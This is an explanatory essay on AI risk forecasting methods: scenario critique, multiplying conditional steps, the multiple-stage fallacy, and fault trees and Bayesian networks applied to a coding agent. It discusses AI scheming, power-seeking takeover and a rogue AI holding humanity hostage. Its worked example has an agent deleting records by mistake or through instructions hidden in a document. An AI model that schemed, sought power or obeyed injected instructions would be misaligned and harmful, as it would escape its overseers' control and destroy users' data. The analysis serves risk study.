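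If the technology that produces the weapon usually strengthens the defences too, then the story's devastating weapon and weak defences are negatively correlated, and the probability of having both is lower than the product of their separate probabilities.

Lifland's account of the race ending contains a reply. He told Filan that by 2030 people have handed nearly everything over to AI, and both the American and the Chinese systems are misaligned. Better defences don't protect people from the AI that operates them. He thinks the biological weapon is one of many methods that would have worked by then. So the disagreement is about whether people, or AIs that are really on their side, will still control strong defences when a misaligned AI becomes dangerous. The grading gives Buterin some support, since a lead of 0–2 months makes it less likely that one company's AI will be far ahead of the others.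 But close competition also makes each company more reluctant to slow down.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because forecasters have no similar past events to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. A forecaster's good record on elections or wars is little evidence of skill at judging unprecedented events.

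Their objection is strong against any precise figure for the outcome, but it doesn't show that the probability is low, since an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high. It is much weaker against predictions about next year's revenue, which anyone can check. AI 2027 concedes part of the point, describing its task as impossible but worth attempting. The AI Futures Project later published a piece with Narayanan and Kapoor on where the two groups agree.

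### What an improbable scenario is good for

A scenario can expose a weakness in a plan even if the scenario will almost certainly not happen. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that people who favour a policy should try to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. The project expects many proposals to run into difficulties that show how the proposals could be improved.

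A rule might require a company to stop using a model once it has conclusive evidence that the model is scheming. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers find several warning signs, but each has an innocent explanation and the case remains circumstantial, so the rule would never take effect. The same problem would arise in any future where the evidence is suggestive but inconclusive, with or without Agent-4, a Chinese theft or the year 2027. Together, such futures are far more probable than the specific scenario in *AI 2027*.

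Lifland and his co-authors had similar trouble with their slowdown ending. They wanted a version in which people survive even if making AI safe takes longer than a few months. Lifland told Filan that they tried for some time but could not write one that seemed realistic, because the international politics it needed were too implausible. This is weak evidence that success would be difficult, since they may have missed a workable path. Finding a realistic version would also have been weak evidence that success is possible, because a writer who can choose every detail may find a story in which a bad policy works.

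In the AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation and claims only that it is plausible enough to aim for. A low probability that governments will adopt the plan is therefore not an objection to the plan itself, although it matters to anyone deciding how much effort to spend promoting it. Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of that probability by the time he discussed the plan on a Lawfare podcast.

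Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that planners who use a single scenario are more likely to *anchor* on it, which means basing every later estimate on the first one they saw. The experiments on detailed stories suggest that vivid detail could make anchoring worse.

Other groups write several scenarios at once. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties in different ways to produce five contrasting futures. *The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, also presents five, chosen partly because they differ from one another, which range from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion. A policy that works in all five is less likely to depend on one assumption happening to be true. But GO-Science states that its scenarios can overlap and that the real future will mix elements of them,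 so it would be a mistake to divide 100% probability among them.

### Breaking a scenario into questions

Forecasters can also split a scenario into questions they can answer and score one at a time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* describes a way to choose the questions. A *conditional tree* starts with a question about an event in the next few years. Each answer leads to another question, and the tree ends with the outcome people care about. The forecaster gives a probability for each answer, assuming the earlier answers on that path are correct. By the chain rule, multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the joint probability of that path.

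The best questions are those whose answers would change the final forecast most. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% probability to human extinction from AI by 2100. She thinks there is a 40% chance that revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, will double every two years until 2030. If it does, she will raise her forecast to 8%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 3%. (The weighted average of 8% and 3% must equal her present 5%.) Even an interesting question is no use for this purpose if every answer would leave her forecast at 5%.

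The institute tried the method between May 2022 and October 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of highly skilled generalist forecasters. Interviews produced 75 questions. *Conditional on the following events*, a forecasting question taken from the study, includes the one about revenue and another about whether people will shut down an AI system before 2050 because it seeks power. Eight of the generalists then estimated how much the answers would change their forecasts of extinction. On average, the new questions that would have answers by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites.

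That result comes from only eight people, and it measures how much they expected to change their minds, not whether the change would make them more accurate. Public forecasting may eventually provide a better test. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of the questions to anyone, in a series that runs until 2100.

A tree for *AI 2027* would include the conditional probabilities that Marcus found missing. Its questions might be whether AI will automate all coding by 2029, whether superintelligence would then follow within two years, and whether people would then remain in control. Two forecasters who disagree about the ending could find out which question they answer differently. They could score only some of their answers, though, because a forecast of what a committee would do after China steals the model can't be tested unless the theft happens.

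## When is it right to multiply the steps of an AI risk argument?

Several writers have used conditional trees to estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, or to transform the economy, by a given date. They list the steps that lead to the outcome, estimate each step's probability assuming the earlier steps have happened, and multiply these probabilities. Others who work on AI risk distrust the method because anyone who lists enough steps can make almost any outcome look improbable.

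By the chain rule, multiplying the probability of each step given the earlier ones gives the probability that every listed step happens. The result can still mislead if the estimates don't fully account for the earlier steps, or if the outcome could happen without some of the steps. The three estimates below were all made with the need for conditional probabilities in mind, but critics still say such estimates are too low.

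### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The systems he considered outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. The table calls these "strategic systems".

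| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build strategic systems | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.14 |
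| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term prospects | 0.95 | 0.051 |

For example, Carlsmith's figure of 0.65 for the trillion-dollar damage assumes that the earlier premises are true. He expected smaller accidents to give people some warning, and he expected companies to have strong reasons to avoid such expensive mistakes. But if the earlier premises are true, people badly want these systems and the dangerous ones are easier to build. He wrote that the probability of serious failures "goes up a lot" on that supposition.

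Carlsmith raised his estimate of the risk from about 5% to above 10% in a note of May 2022. Faster progress in AI probably can't account for the whole increase, because even certainty about the first premise would raise the product only to 7.9%. He also never treated the original figure as precise. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%.

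### Ten conditions for transformative AI by 2043

In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated the probability of *transformative AGI* by 2043, meaning roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work for no more than a human would cost. They stressed that this is a demanding standard. It excludes superhuman AI that is very expensive to run, as well as cheap AI that is good at some jobs and bad at others.

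| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 0.60 |
| They find a way for the AI to learn faster than humans do | 0.40 |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 0.16 |
| Companies invent good, cheap robots and make them in large numbers | 0.60 |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 0.46 |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 0.70 |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 0.90 |
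| Wars do not derail it | 0.70 |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 0.90 |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 0.95 |

The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders added that a product above 10% would require figures that felt unreasonably high, and that even 3% seemed unlikely.

More than three years later, some of the conditions can be partly checked. No war, pandemic or depression has derailed AI development so far. If those risks are spread evenly over the twenty years, getting through the first three raises the probability of avoiding all of them from 0.60 to 0.65, which raises the overall probability only from 0.40% to 0.43%. Companies have spent heavily on chips and power, but the condition requires enough of both for AI to do most of the world's work. The prices of today's models don't show whether the cost condition will be met, because it concerns a system that can do nearly any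 job, and nobody has built one. The five technical conditions account for most of the low total, and none of them can be judged true or false yet.

### Five ways to avoid catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and listed five things that might prevent this. For example, the AI might be *aligned*, meaning that its goals are compatible with human interests. He estimated each probability assuming that the earlier safeguards had failed.

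| Safeguard | Works | Fails | Product of failures so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ordinary training makes the AI aligned | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| More sophisticated methods make it aligned | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.081 |
| A near miss leads people to shut AI down | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.032 |
| AI can't defeat humanity | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.026 |

Bentham's Bulldog therefore put the probability that misaligned AI would kill or disempower everyone at 2.6%. He thought this made the average person much more likely to be killed by a misaligned superintelligence than by a car accident, and he called for far more work on prevention.

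### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6% for all six. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%.

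In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used Silver's 2% forecast for Trump as a clear example of a mistake he had previously called the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains that 2% may have been reasonable in 2015, when Trump's success would have surprised many people. Silver's more likely error was to think that Trump, after passing four stages, would still have only an even chance at each remaining one.

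Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, applied the idea to Bentham's Bulldog's review. Following Yudkowsky, he divides the fallacy into three parts:

- **Too little updating.** People should estimate each later step as if they had seen all the earlier ones happen, but they don't change their minds enough.
- **Neglected routes.** The outcome may be possible without some of the listed steps.
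- **Middling probabilities.** People are reluctant to give figures close to 0 or 1, so a long enough list will make anything look improbable.

Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the charge. He agreed that people could mislead themselves in this way, but said he had explicitly conditioned on the failure of the earlier safeguards. He also thought his case differed from Silver's. If Trump got through three stages, he would very probably get through the rest, whereas even a misaligned AI that gave no warning might fail to kill everyone. He added that people can also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all.

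Harms accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful, but he thinks the review makes all three mistakes. In his view, a writer who says he is conditioning on the earlier steps may still not have changed his estimates enough.

Some of their disagreement has nothing to do with multiplication. Harms objects to counting "nobody ever builds it" as a reason for optimism, because the book is about what happens if somebody does, and its authors want a ban. Leaving that safeguard out raises the total only from 2.6% to 2.9%. He also doubts that training AI on human approval will produce alignment, since it can reward a model for telling people what they want to hear. Someone who shared those doubts and gave each kind of alignment method only a 10% chance of working would get 23% from the same five-step calculation.

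### Updating on the earlier steps

Bentham's Bulldog gives ordinary training a 0.7 chance of producing aligned AI, and gives more sophisticated methods the same chance if ordinary training fails. But that failure would be evidence that alignment is hard, which is a reason to expect less of the other methods too.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose alignment is easy with probability 5/7 and hard with probability 2/7. Ordinary training and the sophisticated methods each work with probability 0.9 if alignment is easy and 0.2 if it is hard, so each has a 0.7 probability of working overall. If ordinary training fails, the probability that alignment is hard rises from 0.29 to 0.76, and the probability that the sophisticated methods will work falls from 0.7 to 0.37. Both approaches then fail with probability 0.19, compared with 0.09 in the review. With the other three figures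 unchanged, the risk of catastrophe rises from 2.6% to 5.5%.

This doesn't prove the review wrong. Bentham's Bulldog has reasons for optimism that might still hold if ordinary training fails, such as the hope that researchers can experiment on weaker systems and use them to help align stronger ones. If 0.7 is his figure for a world in which ordinary training has failed, he is right to multiply it. But he should then be more than 70% confident in the sophisticated methods when he doesn't assume that failure. A reader could test whether he has updated by asking him for both figures.

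The last two safeguards could also fail for the same reason. If nobody sees a near miss because AI becomes capable very quickly or hides its intentions well, the same trait would make it more likely to win a conflict with humanity. However, raising the probability that AI could defeat everyone from 0.8 to 0.95 only increases the total to 3.1%, because 0.8 is already high.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders stated the probabilities of their ten conditions as conditional ones, so multiplying them is valid, despite some readers' objection that only independent probabilities can be multiplied. Those readers also said that cheap AI and a large supply of chips obviously go together, which still matters for the estimates. The 0.46 for chips and power has to describe a world where AI can already do a person's work for under $25 an hour and robots are cheap and plentiful. Investors in that world would have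 an enormous incentive to build factories and power stations, so 0.46 looks low unless physical limits on construction are the main obstacle.

It is hard to imagine having been wrong several times in a row. AronT (2023), in *Multiple stages of fallacy*, a LessWrong post, compares this situation to trading shares. Someone who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft, then Walmart, then Pfizer should hesitate to bet against it on Boeing. She may have learned nothing about Boeing, but she has learned that market prices are more accurate than her own estimates. In the same way, a sceptic who supposes that three steps he thought unlikely have all happened should give more weight to the people who expected them, even if he can't see what he missed.

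### Routes that skip a step

Trump never needed to pass Silver's sixth stage, a contested party convention, because he won enough delegates during the fifth. Multiplying all six probabilities would therefore have understated his chances even if every figure had been correct.

Carlsmith calls his own product a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if some of his six premises are false. For example, people might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. He would have added one or two percentage points to his 5% for such catastrophes. AronT agrees that the omission is small here, because an AI takeover would usually involve most of the six premises. The main exception he can imagine is a loss of control to large groups of AI systems that are each individually aligned.

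The omissions matter more for the five safeguards. Bentham's Bulldog separately gives about 8% to people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, about three times the 2.6% he gives for misaligned AI. If the two outcomes exclude each other, their probabilities add up to about 11%. He states both figures, but a reader who remembers only the 2.6% will greatly underestimate the danger he sees.

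Harms describes other routes to catastrophe that bypass the list. Even if almost every superintelligent AI were aligned, a single rogue one might hold humanity hostage with a weapon that could kill everyone. People might also lose power gradually, without any AI attacking them, because they could not compete with AI or had to hand decisions over to it to keep up. There may also be routes nobody has thought of. Soares and Lifland similarly object to framing catastrophe as the result of many things going wrong, since survival may also require many things to go right.

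A list can also include a step that isn't necessary. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require AI to learn faster than humans do, but a company could perhaps train one system slowly and then copy it millions of times. If that would be enough, the learning condition is unnecessary, and removing it raises the joint probability from 0.4% to 1.0%.

### Figures that avoid the extremes

Suppose the correct probability of some outcome is 0.9, and someone splits it into 24 steps. If they give each step a probability of 0.95, they will sound confident at every stage, but the product is 0.29. To produce 0.9, the steps must average about 0.996, which most people would consider reckless even though it is correct here.

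Reluctance to sound so sure would also lower the three estimates. The table compares each published total with the total obtained by using 0.5 at every step. The "typical figure" is the number that, used at every step, would give the published total.

| Estimate | Steps | Published total | Typical figure | Total with 0.5 at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six premises | 6 | 5.1% | 0.61 | 1.6% |
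| Ten conditions | 10 | 0.4% | 0.58 | 0.1% |
| Five safeguards | 5 | 2.6% | 0.48 | 3.1% |

All three typical figures are fairly close to one half. A reluctance to give extreme probabilities would produce this, but so could honest estimates of uncertain steps. Either way, the number of steps has a large effect on the total. To reach 10%, a list of five steps needs a typical figure of 0.63, while a list of ten needs 0.79. The length of their list is part of the reason Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found that a total of 10% required unreasonably high figures.

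Bentham's Bulldog considers someone who finds the details too hard to judge and gives each of the five steps 50%. That person would arrive at 3.1%, close to the 2.6% that Bentham's Bulldog reaches himself. With the same knowledge of AI, she would have arrived at 12.5% if the argument had three steps and 0.1% if it had ten. A probability of 50% may fairly express ignorance about one question, but it can't be a neutral answer to every question on a list of arbitrary length. Middling probabilities for the steps can also imply an extreme view of the outcome, since a 2.6% chance of catastrophe is a 97.4% chance of avoiding it.

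Harms makes the same point with an example in which multiplying exaggerates the danger. Someone estimates the chance that humanity will survive superintelligent AI in 2026, then in 2027 if it survived 2026, and so on for a hundred years. Knowing nothing in particular about 2093, she might put the chance of survival that year at 99%. If she gives every year the same figure, her caution about each year compounds, and she will conclude that AI has a 63% chance of killing everyone within the century.

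The multiple-stage fallacy can inflate a risk as easily as it can hide one, depending on whether the list contains the requirements for safety or for catastrophe. In a fictional dialogue on LessWrong, a pessimist argues that some two dozen things will change when AI becomes more powerful than people, and that nobody could prepare for all of them correctly at the first attempt. The other speaker asks why this isn't a multiple-stage fallacy, since one could have argued in the same way that a computer would never draw good pictures because it would have to get hands, birds, colours and composition right all at once. Those problems had largely the same solution, and image generators now exist. A commenter replied that developers had been able to improve image generators gradually because a bad picture does little harm. That is a good reply, but it relies on a claim about AI and its dangers rather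 than on the length of the list.

### Is there evidence that the method gives low answers?

One LessWrong commenter jokes about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the chain rule is false. He agrees that people treat optional steps as required and fail to condition properly, but he thinks the name "multiple stage fallacy" has encouraged readers to dismiss any argument with several steps without looking for the error. If every required step has the right conditional probability, the product is right however many steps there are. The question is therefore whether people who use the method tend to give probabilities that are too low.

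AronT thinks they do, and is about 75% confident that his argument is largely correct. His main reason is that the same general beliefs influence several estimates. Someone who expects technologies to advance in sudden jumps, for example, may think both that alignment will be hard and that a misaligned AI could take over before anyone reacts.

To illustrate this, AronT used the probabilities that the reviewers of Carlsmith's report had given to its six premises. For each of the 15 pairs of premises, he calculated whether reviewers who gave a high probability to one also tended to give a high probability to the other. The correlation was positive for 13 pairs. If the correlations had been independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability of at least 13 positive ones would have been 0.4%.

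He warns readers to put almost no trust in this result. The 15 correlations come from the same few people and are not independent, so the 0.4% is not a valid significance level. He left out one anonymous reviewer and had to split some of Soares's combined estimates between premises himself. He also wonders whether he would have reported the result if it had gone against him.

Even a reliable correlation would not show that any reviewer had updated too little, because the reviewers may hold different but consistent views of the world. But the correlation would affect anyone who combined their answers. Suppose one reviewer gives each of the six premises a probability of 0.9 and another gives each 0.3. Multiplying each reviewer's answers gives 53% and 0.07%, which average 27%. Averaging their answers for each premise first gives 0.6, and multiplying those six averages gives only 4.7%.

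AronT also says he has often seen people claim that the method produces low answers in practice, but has seen no good evidence for it. A commenter on his post suggested that an expert might have a 90% chance of not underestimating the first probability, then 80% for the next, then 70%, 60%, 55% and 50%, because each conditional probability is harder to judge than the last. That leaves only an 8% chance of getting through six steps without an underestimate. The commenter may have been joking, since this calculation also multiplies six guesses. It also leaves out the possibility that an overestimate at one step will cancel an underestimate at another.

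*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) makes the best case for the method. Kaufman had written a post estimating the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work, and Yudkowsky had called it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that all his figures were conditional on the earlier steps. He thought it unlikely, for instance, that running a simulation of his brain would cost too much, because a society that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He had also considered other routes to success, but gave the main alternative, physical revival, less than a 0.1% chance. He conceded one error, since corrected, in his first version, which had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

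He also pointed out that two alleged failures, Silver's and his own, are too few to judge a method by. Businesses routinely multiply steps to estimate how many people will buy a product, and he reports that this works much better than guessing the final figure directly. Suppose 20% of a shop's online visitors put something in their basket, half of those go to the payment page, and 80% of those pay. Then 8% of visitors become customers. The shop measures each percentage among people who reached that step, so it doesn't have to guess how completing the earlier steps changes a visitor's chance of completing the next one.

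A forecaster who commented on Carlsmith's report said that he and others had used chains of up to four steps for questions about politics. For example, people tend to overrate the chance of a war after a border clash, and asking what else would have to happen lowers their estimates. Forecasters can score such questions within months or years and learn whether their chains are too pessimistic. For an AI catastrophe, they lack past cases for each step and could not score their forecasts afterwards.

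### What a single estimate can hide

Carlsmith discussed all three problems in his 2021 report: the difficulty of imagining that earlier premises are true, the effect of the number of premises, and the possibility that the conclusion is true although a premise is false. He still preferred to give separate figures, because a forecaster who compresses an argument into one or two premises, or estimates the conclusion directly, may not notice how many claims the argument depends on. He called this "hiding conjunctiveness".

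Someone might give AI takeover by 2070 a probability of 40% because the story seems plausible as a whole. If she also thinks there is only a 50% chance that anyone will build a sufficiently capable AI by then, she is committed to an 80% chance of takeover once it exists, which she may not believe. The people in Bar-Hillel's study who preferred a bet on seven likely draws to a bet on a single even chance made this kind of mistake.

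Carlsmith adds that a possible bias in one method does not show that another method is better, and that some outcomes do require many things to happen. In a later discussion of the report, he predicted that most people who rejected his answer would also reject his figures for particular premises. Disagreement about particular premises is useful because both sides can see which questions to investigate. If two people exchange only their totals, such as 5% and 50%, they can't tell whether they disagree about the speed of progress, the difficulty of alignment or the chance of stopping an AI that has begun to do serious damage.

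### Checking a list of steps

A reader can test a multi-step estimate without replacing every figure in it.

One way to check the probabilities is to assume the first few steps have happened and calculate the chance of catastrophe that remains. Carlsmith's figures imply that if power-seeking AI had already done over $1 trillion of damage, there would still be a 62% chance of avoiding catastrophe by 2070. Bentham's Bulldog's figures imply a 68% chance of avoiding it after every attempt at alignment had failed. Anyone who would think catastrophe much more likely in those situations than these figures imply should raise the probabilities of the later steps. Silver could have found his error this way before the first vote.

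Multiplying the steps can count the same doubt twice. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 0.38 chance that none of their five possible disruptions will derail progress. Multiplying by that figure is appropriate if their technical estimates assume no disruptions. But if cheap AI, robots and vast numbers of chips all exist by 2043, nothing has derailed them, so someone whose technical estimates already allow for wars and regulation should leave out the last five conditions. The total would then be 1.1%.

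One way to check a multiplied estimate is to join steps together or split them again and see whether the result changes. In an appendix, Carlsmith reduced his six premises to three, with probabilities of 0.65, 0.35 and 0.20, and again got about 5%. He also restated the argument in terms of avoiding catastrophe and got about a 95% chance of avoiding it. He admitted that this was a weak check, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. The check would be more convincing if people who had never seen those six estimated the three. For the five safeguards, the most useful question is whether ordinary and sophisticated methods together have a 91% chance of producing aligned AI, since the two 70% figures imply that.

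A forecaster can also estimate how probable the outcome would be if at least one step failed. Carlsmith adds one or two percentage points for such cases, which implies that this probability is between 1% and 2%. A forecaster who thinks it is 10% should add more than nine points instead, and most of the risk she sees would then lie outside his six premises.

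## How are claims combined when there are several routes or unknown dependence?

Many outcomes can come about in more than one way. The chain rule gives the probability of each route, but the outcome happens if any of the routes does, so its probability is that of a disjunction. For two claims:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Adding P(A) to P(B) double-counts the cases in which both claims are true, so we subtract P(A and B). With a longer list of claims, it is usually easier to find the probability that none is true and subtract it from 1.

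Suppose the safety lead wants to know how likely it is that her company's coding agent will delete the customer records this year. The agent might misread a task and issue a deletion command, or an outsider might trick it into issuing one by hiding instructions in a document it reads. Either command would work only if the agent has permission to change the live database, and she isn't sure whether it does.

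| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Access: the agent can change the live database | 0.5 |
| Mistake: it misreads a task and issues a deletion command, given access | 0.4 |
| Attack: an outsider tricks it into issuing one, given access | 0.3 |

The mistake route has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.20, and the attack route has a probability of 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15. If the agent has access, and mistakes and attacks are then independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.58. The overall probability that the company loses its records is therefore 0.5 × 0.58, or 0.29.

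### What catastrophe needs and what survival needs

The safety lead can describe these facts as a list of what must go wrong or a list of what must go right. For the records to be lost, the agent must have access (0.5) and then issue a harmful command (0.58), which gives 0.29. For the records to be kept, the company must escape both the mistake route (0.8) and the attack route (0.89, given that it escaped the first), which gives 0.71. The two answers add up to 1, as they should. But someone who knew very little and gave every step a probability of 0.5 would get a 25% chance of loss from the first list and a 75% chance from the second.

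Soares made this kind of objection to Carlsmith's six-premise estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the 1.6% produced by six steps with a 50% chance each and the 12.5% produced by three, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the format. Carlsmith had also restated the argument in terms of avoiding catastrophe, but Soares did not accept this as a check, because in that version people survive if *any* premise fails, so a 50% chance for each premise would put survival at 63 in 64.

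Soares wanted a list of things that survival requires. In his example, people will survive to 2070 only if they have at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be pretty easy, and AI researchers take it seriously and handle it competently. Someone trying to sound suitably uncertain might assign these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said these weren't his own figures. He argued that a forecaster who finds both this list and the list of conditions for catastrophe reasonable has to reconcile them, since a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 22.5% chance of survival can't both be right.

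Lifland makes a similar complaint in his review of the report. He thinks forecasters should ask how people could reach a "win condition" with AI, a term from strategy board games for a position from which a player is very likely to win. It would have to be a position in which nobody is likely to release a dangerous system later. Carlsmith's premises instead lead readers to imagine one AI system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it will take over.

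The number of developers can greatly affect the probability that someone releases a dangerous system. If ten developers each have a 95% chance of never releasing one, and their chances are independent, the probability that none of them releases one is about 60%. A reader who pictured only one such developer would put the danger at 5% instead of 40%. Lifland adds that the right probability for some of Carlsmith's premises may therefore be very high.

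Carlsmith accepted some of this. He found Soares's survival list helpful, and he was already considering a higher probability for his fifth premise, because most worlds in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may be ones in which it takes over. But he denied that every argument can equally well be written either way. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them requires several unlikely things, and a forecaster should multiply their probabilities. He thought the skill lies in finding how many separate claims an argument depends on. If one fact makes several premises more likely, such as Donald Trump being a very effective campaigner, that fact should become a premise itself, with some probability left for the outcome if it is false.

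He also doubted that survival requires everything on Soares's list. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If survival were certain with all three conditions and had a 20% chance otherwise, its probability would be 38% instead of 22.5%. Carlsmith replied to Lifland that the probability of reaching a very good future depends on much that his report did not cover, such as the misuse of aligned AI. Lifland agreed that some of this was outside the report's scope, but thought that even forecasting obvious catastrophes requires an account of which situations would be stable.

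Soares and Lifland also estimated Carlsmith's six premises and got about 69% and 30%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%, so the framing can't account directly for most of their disagreement with him. Lifland put the risk of any catastrophe caused by AI at 35–40%, so routes outside the six premises added only five to ten percentage points. The framing may still have influenced the figures people gave for each premise. Soares suspected it had influenced his, since he got 77% from a three-premise version of the same argument.

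### When a list of routes exaggerates the risk

A conclusion that could come true by many routes can still be very improbable if the routes share a premise. People sometimes call the case for such a conclusion "disjunctive" and leave readers to infer that it is probable.

Suppose a forecaster lists ten routes to an AI takeover by 2035 and gives each a probability of 10%. Adding them gives 100%, which would be right only if no two routes could happen together. If the routes were independent, the probability of at least one happening would be about 65%. But suppose every route requires somebody to build superintelligent AI by then, which has a probability of 20%, and each route has a 50% chance if that happens. Each route still has a probability of 10%, but the probability of at least one happening can't exceed 20%, however many such routes she adds.

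Small overestimates also accumulate across routes. Twenty independent routes at 2% each give a total of 33%, but if the correct figure for each is 0.1%, the total should be 2%. A forecaster may feel that 2% is cautious for a single odd route, and the experiments on unpacking suggest that people give some probability to almost any case they are shown.

This is the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy, and the remedy is again to update on the earlier items. Here that means supposing that the early routes have *not* happened, which often makes the later ones less probable. The safety lead's attack route has a probability of 0.15, but it falls to 0.11 on the supposition that the mistake route does not happen. Escaping the first route is some evidence that the agent has no access, in which case an attack would do no harm either. She can safely add the routes if she uses these reduced figures:

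0.20 + 0.80 × 0.1125 = 0.29

### Fault trees and common causes

Engineers have long used *fault trees* to work out how systems such as nuclear plants could fail. The failure goes at the top of the diagram, and gates below it show what could cause it. The event above an AND gate happens only if everything below the gate happens, and the event above an OR gate happens if anything below it does. In the safety lead's tree, an OR gate joins the two routes, and each route has its own AND gate that requires both access and a harmful command.

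She could work up from the bottom, multiplying at each AND gate and then treating the two routes as independent at the OR gate, which would give 1 − 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.32. This is too high because access appears under both AND gates. If the agent has no access, both routes fail, so they succeed together more often than independent routes would.

To correct for this *common cause*, she works out the rest of the tree once with access and once without it, then averages the results:

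0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.29

The tree also shows which precautions would help most. Preventing every attack would lower the risk from 0.29 to 0.20, and preventing every mistake would lower it to 0.15. Taking away the agent's access would eliminate the risk from these routes.

A common cause has the opposite effect at an AND gate, where ignoring it makes failure look too improbable. Suppose the company keeps two backups of its records, each with a 0.1 probability of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both will fail with a probability of 0.01. Engineers who can't list every shared cause often estimate a *beta factor*, which is the share of each component's failures that would disable the other too. With a beta factor of 10%, the probability that both backups fail is about:

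0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09² = 0.018

The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. The correction nearly doubles the risk, although each backup is as reliable as before. Choosing a beta factor requires evidence about how often similar components have failed together, which a company with a new kind of AI agent may not have.

### A small Bayesian network

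The corrected fault tree still assumes that mistakes and attacks are independent once the agent has access. A *Bayesian network* does not need that assumption. Each claim is a point in a diagram, with arrows to the claims it directly affects. Each claim also has a table that gives its probability for every combination of true and false among the claims that directly affect it.

The safety lead might suspect that some versions of the agent are careless about commands, which would make them prone to both mistakes and attacks. She gives a probability of 0.25 that hers is a careless version and assumes that this is independent of access. If she knew which kind of agent she had, mistakes and attacks would be independent.

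| Given access | Careless agent (0.25) | Careful agent (0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Attack | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| At least one of them | 0.88 | 0.44 |

The overall probabilities of a mistake and an attack are still 0.4 and 0.3, but the probability of at least one falls from 0.58 to 0.55 because mistakes and attacks now tend to happen to the same agents. The risk to the records becomes 0.5 × 0.55, or 0.275.

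That is a small change for the extra work, but the network becomes more useful when new evidence arrives. Suppose a careless agent would fail a certain safety test 90% of the time and a careful one 30% of the time. If her agent fails, the probability that it is careless rises from 0.25 to 0.5, which raises the risk through both routes and brings the total to 0.33. If it passes, the total falls to 0.23. After a deletion, she could use the same network to infer the probable cause. The network also accounts for explaining away, in which confirming one cause makes another less probable.

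The network's drawback is that it uses six probabilities where the corrected fault tree used three, and the test adds two more. Without data on how careless agents behave, the extra figures are guesses, and 0.275 is no more trustworthy than 0.29.

### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

If she can't say how mistakes and attacks depend on each other, she can use the Fréchet bounds. The probability of a disjunction is at least that of its most probable part and at most the sum of its parts' probabilities, capped at 1. The risk to the records is therefore between 0.20 and 0.35. It is 0.20 if attacks succeed only in cases where a mistake would also have deleted the records, and 0.35 if the two never coincide.

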